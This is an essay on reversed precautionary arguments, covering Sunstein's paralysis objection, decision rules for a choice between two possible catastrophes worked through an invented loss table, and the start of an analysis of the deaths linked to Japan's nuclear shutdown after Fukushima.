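# When precautionary arguments cut both ways: nuclear power, solar geoengineering, gene drives and AI

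## What the precautionary principle says, and how it can be turned around

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require decision-makers to guard against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Since the 1980s, governments have written versions of it into agreements on the ozone layer, biodiversity and the climate. Opponents of a precaution usually complain that it costs too much. Sometimes they instead argue that the precaution is itself dangerous, so caution is a reason to reject it. This kind of argument is a reversal. Reversals have been central to disputes over nuclear power, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space), gene drives (genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population) and advanced artificial intelligence.

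A smaller dispute, over arsenic in American drinking water, has the same structure. In 2001 the new Bush administration inherited a plan to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) reports that keeping the old limit would, in the worst case, lead to more than 100 deaths a year, while the new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six people. Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency, shared the aim of keeping people from drinking arsenic but worried that the stricter limit could work against it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a longer article Sunstein published in 2003, quotes her as saying that the expense of removing arsenic had already forced water companies in parts of the West and Midwest to close, and that their customers had then dug private wells where the water was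 worse.

### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This applies only if the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective. Even then, Principle 15 does not require any particular measure. It only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay.

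Six years later 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) says that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity. Before selling a new chemical, a company would have to show that it is safe, whereas previously the company's neighbours had to show that it was harmful. Critics seldom quote the statement's last sentence, which calls for examining "the full range of alternatives,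 including no action".

Writers call wordings like Rio's weak and wordings like Wingspread's strong, but there are many positions in between. Sunstein borrows a scale of four versions, from weakest to strongest, from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. Under the first, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires whoever runs a suspect activity to use the best available technology unless they can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. Under the fourth, regulators prohibit the activity until its defenders show that it poses no appreciable risk.

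Sunstein bases his argument on a very strong form of the principle. On his reading, regulators must step in whenever an activity might endanger people's health or safety or damage the environment, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the remedy. He does require a minimum of evidence that the feared harm is plausible, but he sets that threshold low. This version goes further than Wingspread, and his critics have complained about it, but he did not invent it. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that precaution means stopping a suspect activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

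### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

All these wordings are meant for situations where knowledge is incomplete, and decision theorists distinguish how much is missing. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people face *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as a fire insurer can with decades of claims on file. They face *uncertainty* when they know the possible outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none. Low doses of arsenic are an example, since estimates of lives saved ran from 5 to 112 a year. They face *ignorance* when they do not know all the possible outcomes. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 had not considered damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

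The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters because ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability, and under uncertainty those probabilities aren't reliably known. Some philosophers think the precautionary principle is meant for such cases, perhaps by telling regulators to avoid the worst possible outcome. Sunstein answers that anyone who wants such a rule should defend it directly, without calling it the precautionary principle. He adds that research often turns uncertainty into risk, so finding out more can be better than reacting to the worst case. This is good advice when the research can be done before the harm occurs, but it is less helpful when the harm is irreversible and may come first.

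### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's main objection does not depend on any of this. It takes the strong version at its word and runs as follows.

1. A regulator must act against anything that poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence.
2. Restricting an activity also poses possible risks to health, safety or the environment.
3. So the regulator must act against the restriction too.
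4. The same holds for milder restrictions, and for doing nothing.
5. The principle therefore forbids every option, and the regulator gets no guidance from it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Sunstein supports in three ways. First, a restriction can take away "opportunity benefits". Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones. Second, a restriction can create "substitute risks", more often called countervailing risks. These are new or larger dangers caused by the measure itself, as opposed to the target risk it is meant to reduce. Examples include Whitman's private wells and the hazards of the materials that replace asbestos. Third, a single substance can both harm and protect health. Ozone near the ground damages people's health, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so a regulator who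 acts on unproven links has reason both to cut it and to leave it alone.

Lastly, an expensive rule may shorten lives by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates ranging from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million. At those rates, the arsenic limit would cause between 4 and about 30 deaths a year, compared with the 5 to 112 it would prevent. The ranges overlap, so the limit might cause more deaths than it prevents. This is the weakest of the three routes. Economists dispute both the size of the effect and how it would work, and Sunstein does not endorse any of the numbers. He only has to show that such deaths are possible, because a possible harm is enough to trigger the strong version of the principle.

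Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle, not to regulation in general. He thinks the strict arsenic limit, a ban on genetically modified crops or a cut in greenhouse gases might each be right or wrong on the facts, but that the principle gives no way to decide which. If applied in full, he argues, the principle "leads in no direction at all".

### Why people feel guided by it anyway

Sunstein uses psychology to explain why so many people find direction in the principle if it gives none. He argues that people who apply it look at some of the dangers in a situation and overlook the rest, and that well-known habits of mind determine which ones they look at.

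He puts loss aversion first. People mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. In the classic experiments, people given a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more highly than people who had not received one. In regulation, people therefore see a new hazard as a loss from the status quo, but see the cures or crops that a ban prevents only as missed gains.

A belief that nature is benign also makes human intervention look like the main source of danger. Sunstein counters with a study of radiation in England, which attributed 25 of 1,265 annual cancer deaths from ionising radiation to man-made sources and the rest to natural ones. People also judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of well-known men and women. When the men on a list were more famous than the women, people thought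 it included more men, and likewise for women. Similarly, sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline as the memory fades. Sunstein adds that people focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and that they neglect the side effects of regulation.

The experiments are good evidence that people have these habits, but weaker evidence that the habits explain the appeal of the precautionary principle. None of them tested people who were applying the principle, and Sunstein only suggests the connection. He also concedes that people are often too optimistic about their own safety and that officials tend to neglect harms that will arrive after they have left office. A rule that leans towards caution may correct for those habits. The same biases that exaggerate other risks can also lead someone who has vivid examples of overregulation in mind to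 exaggerate the dangers of a precaution.

### Are most cases really two-sided?

Defenders of the principle answer more directly that Sunstein treats an unusual situation as the normal one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that the paralysis objection makes two unstated assumptions, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. The Rio wording contradicts the first by requiring serious or irreversible damage. The second is a factual claim that Randall thinks is usually false.

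In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the kind of case the principle was made for, in which a short-term gain, often for somebody influential, is weighed against a harm that is uncertain or that will fall on people far away or in the future. For example, a manufacturer might want to sell a new solvent that people have managed without so far. If regulators hold it back for two years and it proves harmless, the manufacturer loses two years of sales, but if they let it through and it proves toxic, people fall ill. Waiting doesn't put lives at risk, because the status quo is tolerably safe.

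There is some historical evidence that cases like this are common. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, note that in most of the agency's case studies there were early warnings and nobody took preventive action. The report also covers false alarms, which are precautions against dangers that were not real. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, it examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones. This is evidence against the view that precautions are mostly panics, but it does not show how often a precaution against a real danger causes other harm. The arsenic limit would not count as a false alarm, because arsenic is poisonous, but it could still have driven people to worse wells. False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards, because nobody can observe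 whether a banned substance would have done harm if it had stayed in use.

Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version as a rule about who must do the research. Firms know their own products, and if they carry the burden of proof, they will study the dangers before anyone is hurt. This is a good reason for the Wingspread rule when a firm asks permission to sell something. It is less clear who should carry the burden when both options are dangerous, because then each side is proposing something risky.

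Steel acknowledges that none of these replies resolves a truly two-sided case. Raising the plausibility threshold does not help if the harm that the precaution might do also meets the higher threshold. His own solution is a consistency test. Whoever invokes the principle must state how much evidence, of how serious a harm, is enough to justify a precaution, and then apply the same standard to the harm that the precaution itself might do. If the standard also rules out the precaution, it fails the test and cannot be used to justify that precaution. A standard under which any conceivable harm is enough will nearly always fail, which is Sunstein's point. A more demanding standard may pass, provided that the evidence for the target risk is better than the evidence for the countervailing risk. Where no standard passes, Steel accepts that the principle cannot justify the measure.

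Critics then object that this weak version of the principle is trivial, because nobody demands complete certainty before acting. Yet Sunstein himself cites a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem. Steel argues that the weak version is useful because it rules out any decision method that delays action whenever the numbers are missing.

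### Three ways to turn a precaution around

Whether the principle can guide a decision therefore depends on whether taking the precaution and not taking it are both dangerous. Being able to turn the argument around does not show that they are. People who argue that a precaution is dangerous may be making any of three claims.

Opponents of a precaution may claim it forgoes a benefit. A moratorium (a formal halt, usually until stated conditions are met) on a new crop means food does not become cheaper. They may claim it creates a new danger, as Whitman did about the wells. Or they may claim it leaves an existing danger in place. Sunstein gives the example of DDT, the cheapest and most effective way to fight malaria in some poor countries. A ban there lets malaria go on killing people whom the insecticide would have saved.

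Sunstein's phrase "opportunity benefits" covers both cheaper food and preventable deaths, and treating the two as the same causes a lot of confusion. They differ in the baseline, the state of affairs against which the harms of each option are counted. People who miss out on cheaper food are no worse off than before, but people who die of malaria are worse off, even though the disease was already there.

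A case is symmetric when both acting and refraining carry a plausible risk of catastrophe. Losing a benefit, however large, does not make a case symmetric, because it is not a catastrophe. The benefit belongs in the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, where it may well outweigh the harms. If the benefit is averting a catastrophe, advocates should argue that the precaution leaves an existing danger in place. They then need to show both that the danger is catastrophic and that the restricted technology would plausibly reduce it. Advocates often establish the danger in detail but assume that the technology would reduce it.

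A case is symmetric if the precaution creates a new danger that is catastrophic, and the evidence for that danger meets the standard that the precaution itself had to meet. Some philosophers have tried to soften this by arguing that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. Steel shows that this argument fails to protect the precaution, because a regulation is itself a government action. Any harm it causes falls under the stronger duty, while the protection it offers against other people's activities falls under the weaker one.

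By these standards, the arsenic dispute contains a genuine reversal but is not a symmetric case. Whitman could point to towns where people had ended up with dirtier water because of the cost of clean water. But the deaths on each side number in the tens or low hundreds a year, no outcome is irreversible for the country as a whole, and officials can change the limit if they get it wrong. Better estimates of how many households would turn to wells, and how much arsenic those wells contain, would largely settle the dispute.

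## Decision rules for a choice between two possible catastrophes

Better estimates could largely settle the arsenic dispute, because each side feared a limited harm that officials could later correct. The choice is harder when either using or refusing a technology could end in catastrophe and nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, which differ in how much people must know to apply them and often lead to different decisions.

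A small invented case shows how the decision rules differ. A government is considering a new technology that might protect the country from a serious threat. There are three possibilities: the technology is dangerous, the threat is severe, or neither is true. The case leaves out the possibility that both are true to keep the arithmetic short. The government can use the technology now, refuse it, or research it first and then decide. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

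| | Technology is dangerous | Threat is severe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use now | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Research first | 10 | 40 | 2 |

Using a dangerous technology causes a loss of 100, and refusing one that would have stopped a severe threat causes a loss of 90. Research also causes some loss in every case. Trials of a dangerous technology do some damage, a severe threat continues to do harm during the trials, and if neither danger was real, the government has still paid for the study.

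### Expected value

The usual method is to multiply each loss by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose advisers put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 5%, the chance that the threat is severe at 20% and the chance of neither at 75%. The expected loss is then 5 + 2 + 3.75 = 10.75 for using the technology, 18 for refusing it and 0.5 + 8 + 1.5 = 10 for researching it first. Researching it first therefore has the lowest expected loss, by a margin of only 0.75.

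Now suppose the advisers put the probability of a severe threat at 30% and the chance of neither at 65%. The expected loss is 11.25 for use, 13.8 for research and 27 for refusal, so the government should go ahead at once. The answer changes when the probability of a severe threat passes about 22%. Few experts on an unprecedented threat could say confidently whether its probability was 20% or 25%.

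Expected value needs a full list of outcomes, a probability for each, and losses measured on one numerical scale. Its defenders point out that it already allows for caution, since a large enough loss will dominate the sum even at a low probability. But this only helps people who have a probability to use, and those who don't may be tempted to make one up. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the "tuxedo fallacy", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it treats the world as if it were a casino with known odds.

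Some theorists would give every possibility the same probability when there is no better basis for assigning them. If each column gets a probability of one third, the expected loss is about 38 for use, 30 for refusal and 17 for research. But the result depends on how an analyst divides the possibilities. If the analyst splits the severe threat into a sudden kind and a gradual kind, there are four possibilities instead of three, and the threat gets half the probability. Refusal then has a higher expected loss than use (45 against about 31), although the analyst has no new evidence.

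### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin does not use probabilities. The decision-maker finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst losses are 100 for use, 90 for refusal and 40 for research, so maximin again selects research. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, not numerical losses.

The drawback of maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields a benefit of 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second has only a one in a hundred chance of yielding 5. This fault is more awkward in a two-sided dispute, because a rule meant for people who know very little would then depend on a fine comparison between two guesses. If the government could only use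 or refuse the technology, maximin would favour refusal, because its worst-case damage is 90 and that of use is 100. If someone then revised the damage from the threat from 90 to 101, maximin would favour use.

*The Limits of Precaution* (Hansson, 1997) examines maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concludes that precaution must apply symmetrically, so the worst case of taking a precaution counts too. It also finds that maximin's result depends on which scenarios count as possible. Far-fetched scenarios have to be excluded, but a principled cutoff is difficult to find, and in a two-sided case either party can win the argument by imagining a slightly worse outcome than the other has. Cautious decisions taken one at a time can also add up to an incautious policy. A regulator might approve fifty chemicals separately, each with a tiny chance of disaster, even though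 it would never have approved all fifty together.

Under minimax regret, the government compares each outcome with the best it could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the threat is severe, the best choice is to use the technology and lose 10, so refusing it and losing 90 brings a regret of 80. The government finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

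| Regret | Technology is dangerous | Threat is severe | Neither | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use now | 100 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Research first | 10 | 30 | 2 | 30 |

Maximin and minimax regret both favor research here, but they can lead to different choices. In Hansson's example, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as 5. The worst outcome of treating the lake is then 17, because it could die anyway and the animals would still suffer, while the worst outcome of leaving it alone is 12. Maximin therefore favors leaving it alone. But the largest regret from treating it is 5, and the largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, for failing to save a lake that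 iron would have saved, so minimax regret favors treating it.

Hansson thinks that maximin gives the properly precautionary answer, since treatment could lead to the worse outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Their rule suits two-sided disputes better in one respect, since it counts a failure to rescue as a loss. However, it requires the size of the losses and not just their order. It can also change its ranking of two options when someone adds a third that nobody would choose. Suppose an enthusiast proposes a crash programme that would lose 200 if the technology is dangerous and 20 if there is nothing to fear, but gain 30 if the threat is severe. The largest regret from refusal rises from 80 to 120, while the largest regret from use stays at 100. Use now ranks above refusal only because the added option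 promises an implausibly large gain.

### Gardiner's conditions for using maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by confining it to the cases where it makes sense. In 2006, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he proposed four conditions:

1. Decision-makers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or have only very insecure estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
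3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A household gives up a little money it will hardly miss to protect itself against the risk of losing everything in a fire. The realism condition excludes invented disasters. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other writers have different names for this condition, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

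A symmetric case can meet three of these conditions, since the probabilities may be unknown, the rejected option may be unacceptable, and both dangers may be realistic. But it fails the condition about gains above the minimum. Maximin is sensible when it guarantees an outcome people can live with, and in a symmetric case it doesn't. If the government can only use or refuse the technology, maximin guarantees that it will lose no more than 90, but a loss of 90 is itself a catastrophe, so the government cares a great deal about doing better.

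Steel objects more broadly that most decision rules recommend a precaution with small downsides when it is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so maximin's agreement with common sense in such cases is weak evidence for using it elsewhere. Sunstein similarly thinks that nobody needs a principle to decide such cases. The conditions are still a useful check on worst-case arguments, because anyone who makes one should be able to show that the worst case of their preferred option is acceptable. Research first might meet this standard if a loss of 40 is bearable and reducing it further would matter little.

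### What waiting is worth and what it costs

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why options like doing research first often do well. They considered decisions in which people are unsure of the outcomes, may learn more later, and could do something irreversible in the meantime. Reversible options then deserve extra credit, called option value, because they leave later choices open. For example, clearing a rainforest rules out nearly every other use of it, but a country that waits can still clear it next year.

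The option value can be calculated in the invented case. Suppose research would reveal the truth. The government would then refuse a dangerous technology and lose nothing, use the technology against a severe threat and lose 10, or do nothing if there was nothing to fear. With the threat at 20%, its expected loss would be only 2 if it could have that knowledge immediately and for free. Without research, its best choice is to use the technology, with an expected loss of 10.75, so the knowledge is worth 8.75. Waiting for it adds a loss of 10, 30 or 2, depending on the state of the world, for an average of 8. Research is therefore worth doing, but only by a margin of 0.75.

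With the threat at 30%, the knowledge is worth 8.25 and waiting causes an average loss of 10.8, so the government should use the technology at once, even though it is no safer than before.

To apply this reasoning, people must judge how much the research will reveal, how soon, and whether both choices will still be available when it ends. A study finished after the harm has occurred has no option value. Irreversibility also does not always favour holding back. Chisholm and Clarke point out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so postponing emission cuts is also irreversible.

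In *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for a Swiss federal ethics committee, the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe (2017) calls the downsides of waiting the "price of precaution" and divides them into three parts. Precautions use up time and money, they bring risks of their own, and while people wait, they go without whatever good the activity would have done. All three appear in the invented case, as the 2 spent on needless study, the 10 lost in trials of a dangerous technology and the extra 30 lost to a severe threat during the delay.

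Munthe illustrates the problem with a genetically modified crop that would need no artificial fertiliser or toxic sprays. Scientists think there is a real chance that it would one day alter the ecosystem and cause very serious harm. Precaution seems to require more research, but researchers can always refine the evidence further, and existing farming methods keep damaging the environment in the meantime. He thinks most people would regard an endless wait as "moral lunacy", but would also find it preposterous to plant the crop everywhere tomorrow.

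Munthe concludes that, in practice, regulators should compare options rather than test a new technology against a fixed safety level, because a fixed level ignores the harm done by whatever the technology would replace. Whether a practice is new or old matters only insofar as it affects what people know about it. This approach is fair to both sides of a dispute, but it does not specify how much people should be willing to give up for the sake of precaution. Munthe treats that as an ethical question whose answer depends on the alternatives and the state of knowledge.

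### Sunstein's irreversible-harm and catastrophic-harm principles

Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle but later defended two narrower ones. One of them, the irreversible-harm principle, applies the idea of option value. When regulators know little about a danger that may be irreversible, it makes sense to pay something now to keep the means of preventing it until they know more. As with a financial option, the price can be too high.

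The other principle tells regulators to guard against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Regulators may also not know the probabilities, in which case they face uncertainty rather than risk. His main example is climate change, but he also applies the argument to avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism.

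These grounds have different implications when both options may be catastrophic. If people underrate catastrophic losses, the remedy is to calculate expected value properly, including both catastrophes. If nobody knows the probabilities, officials may look to the worst case, but there are two worst cases. Only the point about political delay distinguishes the options. Officials are likely to neglect whichever catastrophe would come later, so it deserves extra attention. This helps correct a bias, but it does not show that the later catastrophe is the greater danger. Sunstein's narrower principles avoid the paralysis of the strong version when one option is tolerably safe, but when neither is, people still have to weigh one danger against the other.

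### Steel's consistency test

Steel builds each precautionary argument from three adjustable parts instead of looking for one rule to fit every case. The harm condition sets how bad the feared outcome must be, the knowledge condition sets how good the evidence for it must be, and the remedy sets what people should do about an activity that meets both conditions. Each combination is a version of the precautionary principle. One version bans any activity that could lead to irreversible harm. Another requires a substitute, where one is feasible, for any activity that some scientific evidence links to irreversible harm.

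Proportionality limits what these versions can justify. Roughly, the remedy should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. Steel makes this more exact with two requirements. Consistency, the test from his reply to Sunstein, requires that the version used to justify a remedy not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing the less costly of the remedies that pass this test.

Climate policy shows how the test works. Suppose a version of the precautionary principle restricts any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe. Steel argues that greenhouse gas emissions meet this description because they could severely harm many millions of people. He then applies the same standard to a carbon tax, citing estimates that it would cost between 1% and 3.5% of world output by 2050, which is expensive but not catastrophic. This version therefore recommends the tax without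 also forbidding it.

This answers the paralysis objection, since many real precautions, like the tax, do too little harm to be ruled out by the standard that justifies them. Steel rejects an easier answer from another philosopher, Per Sandin, who suggested that precaution always concerns the danger at hand. On that view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection need not consider resistant bacteria as part of the same precaution. Steel sees no reason to ignore a plausible and serious effect of a decision when making it. The test can also defeat a precautionary argument altogether. Steel gives the example of preemptive war, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend such a war, the principle cannot justify it.

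The test requires a clear idea of catastrophe. In a review of Steel's book, the philosopher Neil Manson asks what makes something a health or economic catastrophe and how to compare the two. Steel's climate example avoids this question by comparing an obvious catastrophe with an obvious non-catastrophe. It is also unclear whether lost opportunities count as harms. According to *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017), counting them could be devastating for the principle. Money spent on almost any large precaution could have saved lives elsewhere, so few precautions would pass. This is another reason to keep lost benefits separate from catastrophes.

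### When both harms pass the threshold

In the invented case, suppose that a loss of 80 or more is a catastrophe and that a plausible route to one is enough evidence to forbid an option. The precautionary rule then forbids both using the technology and refusing it. It permits doing research first, because that never loses more than 40. If research is not available, the rule forbids both remaining options.

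Steel next adjusts the knowledge condition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his procedure, people first choose a safety target and treat any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Steel's standards need not be numerical, but the advisers' probabilities can stand in for the strength of the evidence. The technology has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and refusal has a 20% chance, so a standard of 10% would forbid refusal and permit use. The precautionary principle would then require the government to use a technology that might be catastrophic, because the evidence that refusal would cause a catastrophe is stronger.

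Applying the same standard of evidence to both harms can still settle the choice when both are plausible, provided the evidence for one is clearly stronger. If the evidence is about equal, both harms meet the same standards and the test gives no answer. The test also doesn't help someone who cannot tell which evidence is stronger, which is likely when the two dangers are studied in different sciences.

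In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review of Steel's book, Munthe (2015) admires the book's treatment of the principle but argues that consistency tests only whether a version can justify a particular remedy, not whether the version is a good one. People can set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable consistent ways that lead to radically different remedies. Munthe thinks choosing between them requires an ethical argument about how much risk people may impose, which Steel prefers to avoid. This is a serious gap in a two-sided dispute, because each side can be expected to propose a standard of evidence that only the catastrophe it fears would meet. If the sides agreed on the standard before they looked at the evidence, it would be harder for either to tailor it to the conclusion it wanted.

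Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, develop a more recent rule that avoids the need for such a standard. Their formal model gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. The decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie. If several equally bad catastrophes could occur together, the decision-maker minimises their expected number. In the invented case, if a loss of 80 or more is a catastrophe, the rule selects research first because that option has no chance of catastrophe. If research is not available, the rule selects use over refusal, because the chance of catastrophe is 5% with use and 20% with refusal. To apply the rule, the government needs to know only which catastrophe is more likely, not the exact probabilities.

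The rule's weakness is that a small shift in the line between catastrophe and everything else can change its recommendation. Suppose the government lowers the line from a loss of 80 to a loss of 40. Researching first now has a 20% chance of catastrophe, so using the technology, at 5%, becomes the best choice. With the line at 41, researching first would still be best. In this example, counting smaller losses as catastrophes leads to the bolder policy.

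Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, develops this objection with a story from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government is about to decide against a lockdown because its health advisers agree that the number of extra patients in intensive care will stay at least one below the number it regards as catastrophic. Then its least trustworthy expert arrives late and predicts exactly the catastrophic number. Because there is a small chance that he is right, under the rule no economic gain, however large, can justify staying open, even though one more patient cannot matter that much.

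Making the line vague does not solve the problem. If one extra patient never crosses a vague line, economic gains can justify adding patients one at a time until the total is clearly catastrophic. The original policy then ranks above the final one under the rule, so the rankings form a cycle. If the rule forbids any option that another option beats, it may forbid them all, and the paralysis objection returns. Stefánsson allows that the line is less arbitrary for something like human extinction, where almost going extinct may be different in kind from going extinct. He also accepts that the rule may work well in practice when precise probabilities are unavailable.

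There is a purely logical reason for the tie-break. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that some simple forms of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable requirements on choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) extends the proof to cases where people cannot compare all the probabilities or values involved. One of these forms rules out whichever option is more likely to be catastrophic, and rules out neither if they are equally likely to be. If two vaccines are equally likely to kill a patient but the second causes fewer headaches, this form permits either, though any sensible person would choose the second. Steel and Bartha's rule gives the right answer because it takes ordinary harms into account once the chances of catastrophe are equal. It still forbids accepting even a slightly higher chance of catastrophe for any ordinary benefit, which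 most people do whenever they travel by car.

### What a third option changes

The rules disagree most when the government has only two choices.

| Rule | Use or refuse only | With research first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | Research first |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | Research first |
| Expected loss, threat at 20% | Use | Research first |
| Expected loss, threat at 30% | Use | Use |
| Steel's test, with any plausible route to a loss of 80 | No answer | Research first |
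| Lowest chance of a loss of 80 or more | Use | Research first |

Nearly all the decision rules lead to the same choice once "research first" is added as an option. It is the only option with no catastrophic outcome, which counts heavily under rules that focus on catastrophe, although it is not the best choice in any single state of the world. People facing two dangers should therefore look for a third option before they argue about decision rules. That option could be research, a small trial, a reversible version of the technology or a different way of reducing the threat.

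Whether a third option such as research helps depends on the loss it would bring if the threat turned out to be severe, which is 40 in the table. Even if delay were nearly as harmful as refusal, with a loss of 89, maximin and minimax regret would still favour research. But if the probability of the threat is 20%, research no longer has the lowest expected loss once its loss under a severe threat passes 43.75. An official who trusts the probabilities would then use the technology now, while one who distrusts them would wait. Both could claim to be cautious, and they would need better evidence about how much harm the threat would do during the delay to settle the matter.

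## Nuclear power: measuring the harm done by a shutdown

People deciding whether to wait usually have to guess how much harm waiting will do. For nuclear power, researchers have been able to estimate the harm afterwards. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors, and Germany permanently closed eight of its seventeen in 2011. Electricity bills, power plant records and death registers from the following years give some idea of how many deaths these precautions caused.

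The precautionary case against reactors is that accidents are rare but can be very large, with effects that last for decades. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Ukraine reached much of Germany. The Fukushima accident contaminated farmland and fisheries and displaced tens of thousands of people for years. There have been so few major accidents that nobody can say with much confidence how likely the next one is or how bad it would be. Opponents also worry about radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

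Defenders of nuclear power reply that people still need electricity. If a country closes its reactors and burns more coal and gas, the smoke kills people, the carbon dioxide warms the climate, and the cost of the fuel raises electricity prices. This is a claim about a countervailing risk, like Whitman's claim about private wells.

### Electricity prices and cold weather in Japan

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied the effect of electricity prices. Japanese power companies replaced the lost nuclear output mostly with imported fossil fuels, which cost more. Most homes in Japan use electric air conditioners for heating, so households that save electricity in winter often have colder homes.

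The three economists collected monthly figures from 2007 to 2014 on electricity prices, household spending on electricity, deaths and weather in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. Much else changed in Japan after the earthquake, including people's attitudes to saving energy, so the economists relied on differences between regions rather than a simple comparison of before and after. Prices had been similar across the country before the accident. By the end of 2014 they had risen by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, in the far north, but by only 15% in Chugoku, where reactors had supplied just 3% of the electricity. Companies needed the government's permission to raise prices and had to justify each rise by their costs, so the rises were not a response to higher demand from households.

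From these differences, Neidell and colleagues estimated that a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of one or two months. They then estimated how temperature and price together affect deaths. In simplified form, their model is:

log(death rate) = α × cold hours + δ × log(price) + λ × cold hours × log(price) + controls

The most important number, λ, shows whether cold weather kills more people when electricity is expensive. The estimates control for differences between cities, years and seasons. Each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15–19°C, and a 10% price rise added about 0.01% per freezing hour. Prices had no detectable effect on deaths in mild weather, as one would expect if people were dying because their homes were cold. But prices also had no detectable effect between 0 and 4°C, which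 fits that explanation less well, because an hour at those temperatures was about as deadly as an hour below freezing.

The result is 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan responded the same way, the national total was over 4,500. For comparison, the economists cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The evacuation figure comes from the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun*, which interviewed local authorities. The economists conclude that stopping nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

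This conclusion depends on extending the estimate to the whole country, because the deaths from evacuation and radiation total 1,362, slightly more than the 1,280 estimated for the sampled cities. The national total depends heavily on how cold the rest of the country is. The Hokkaido city in the sample has about 2,000 hours below zero a year, while the cities in the Tokyo region have about 40.

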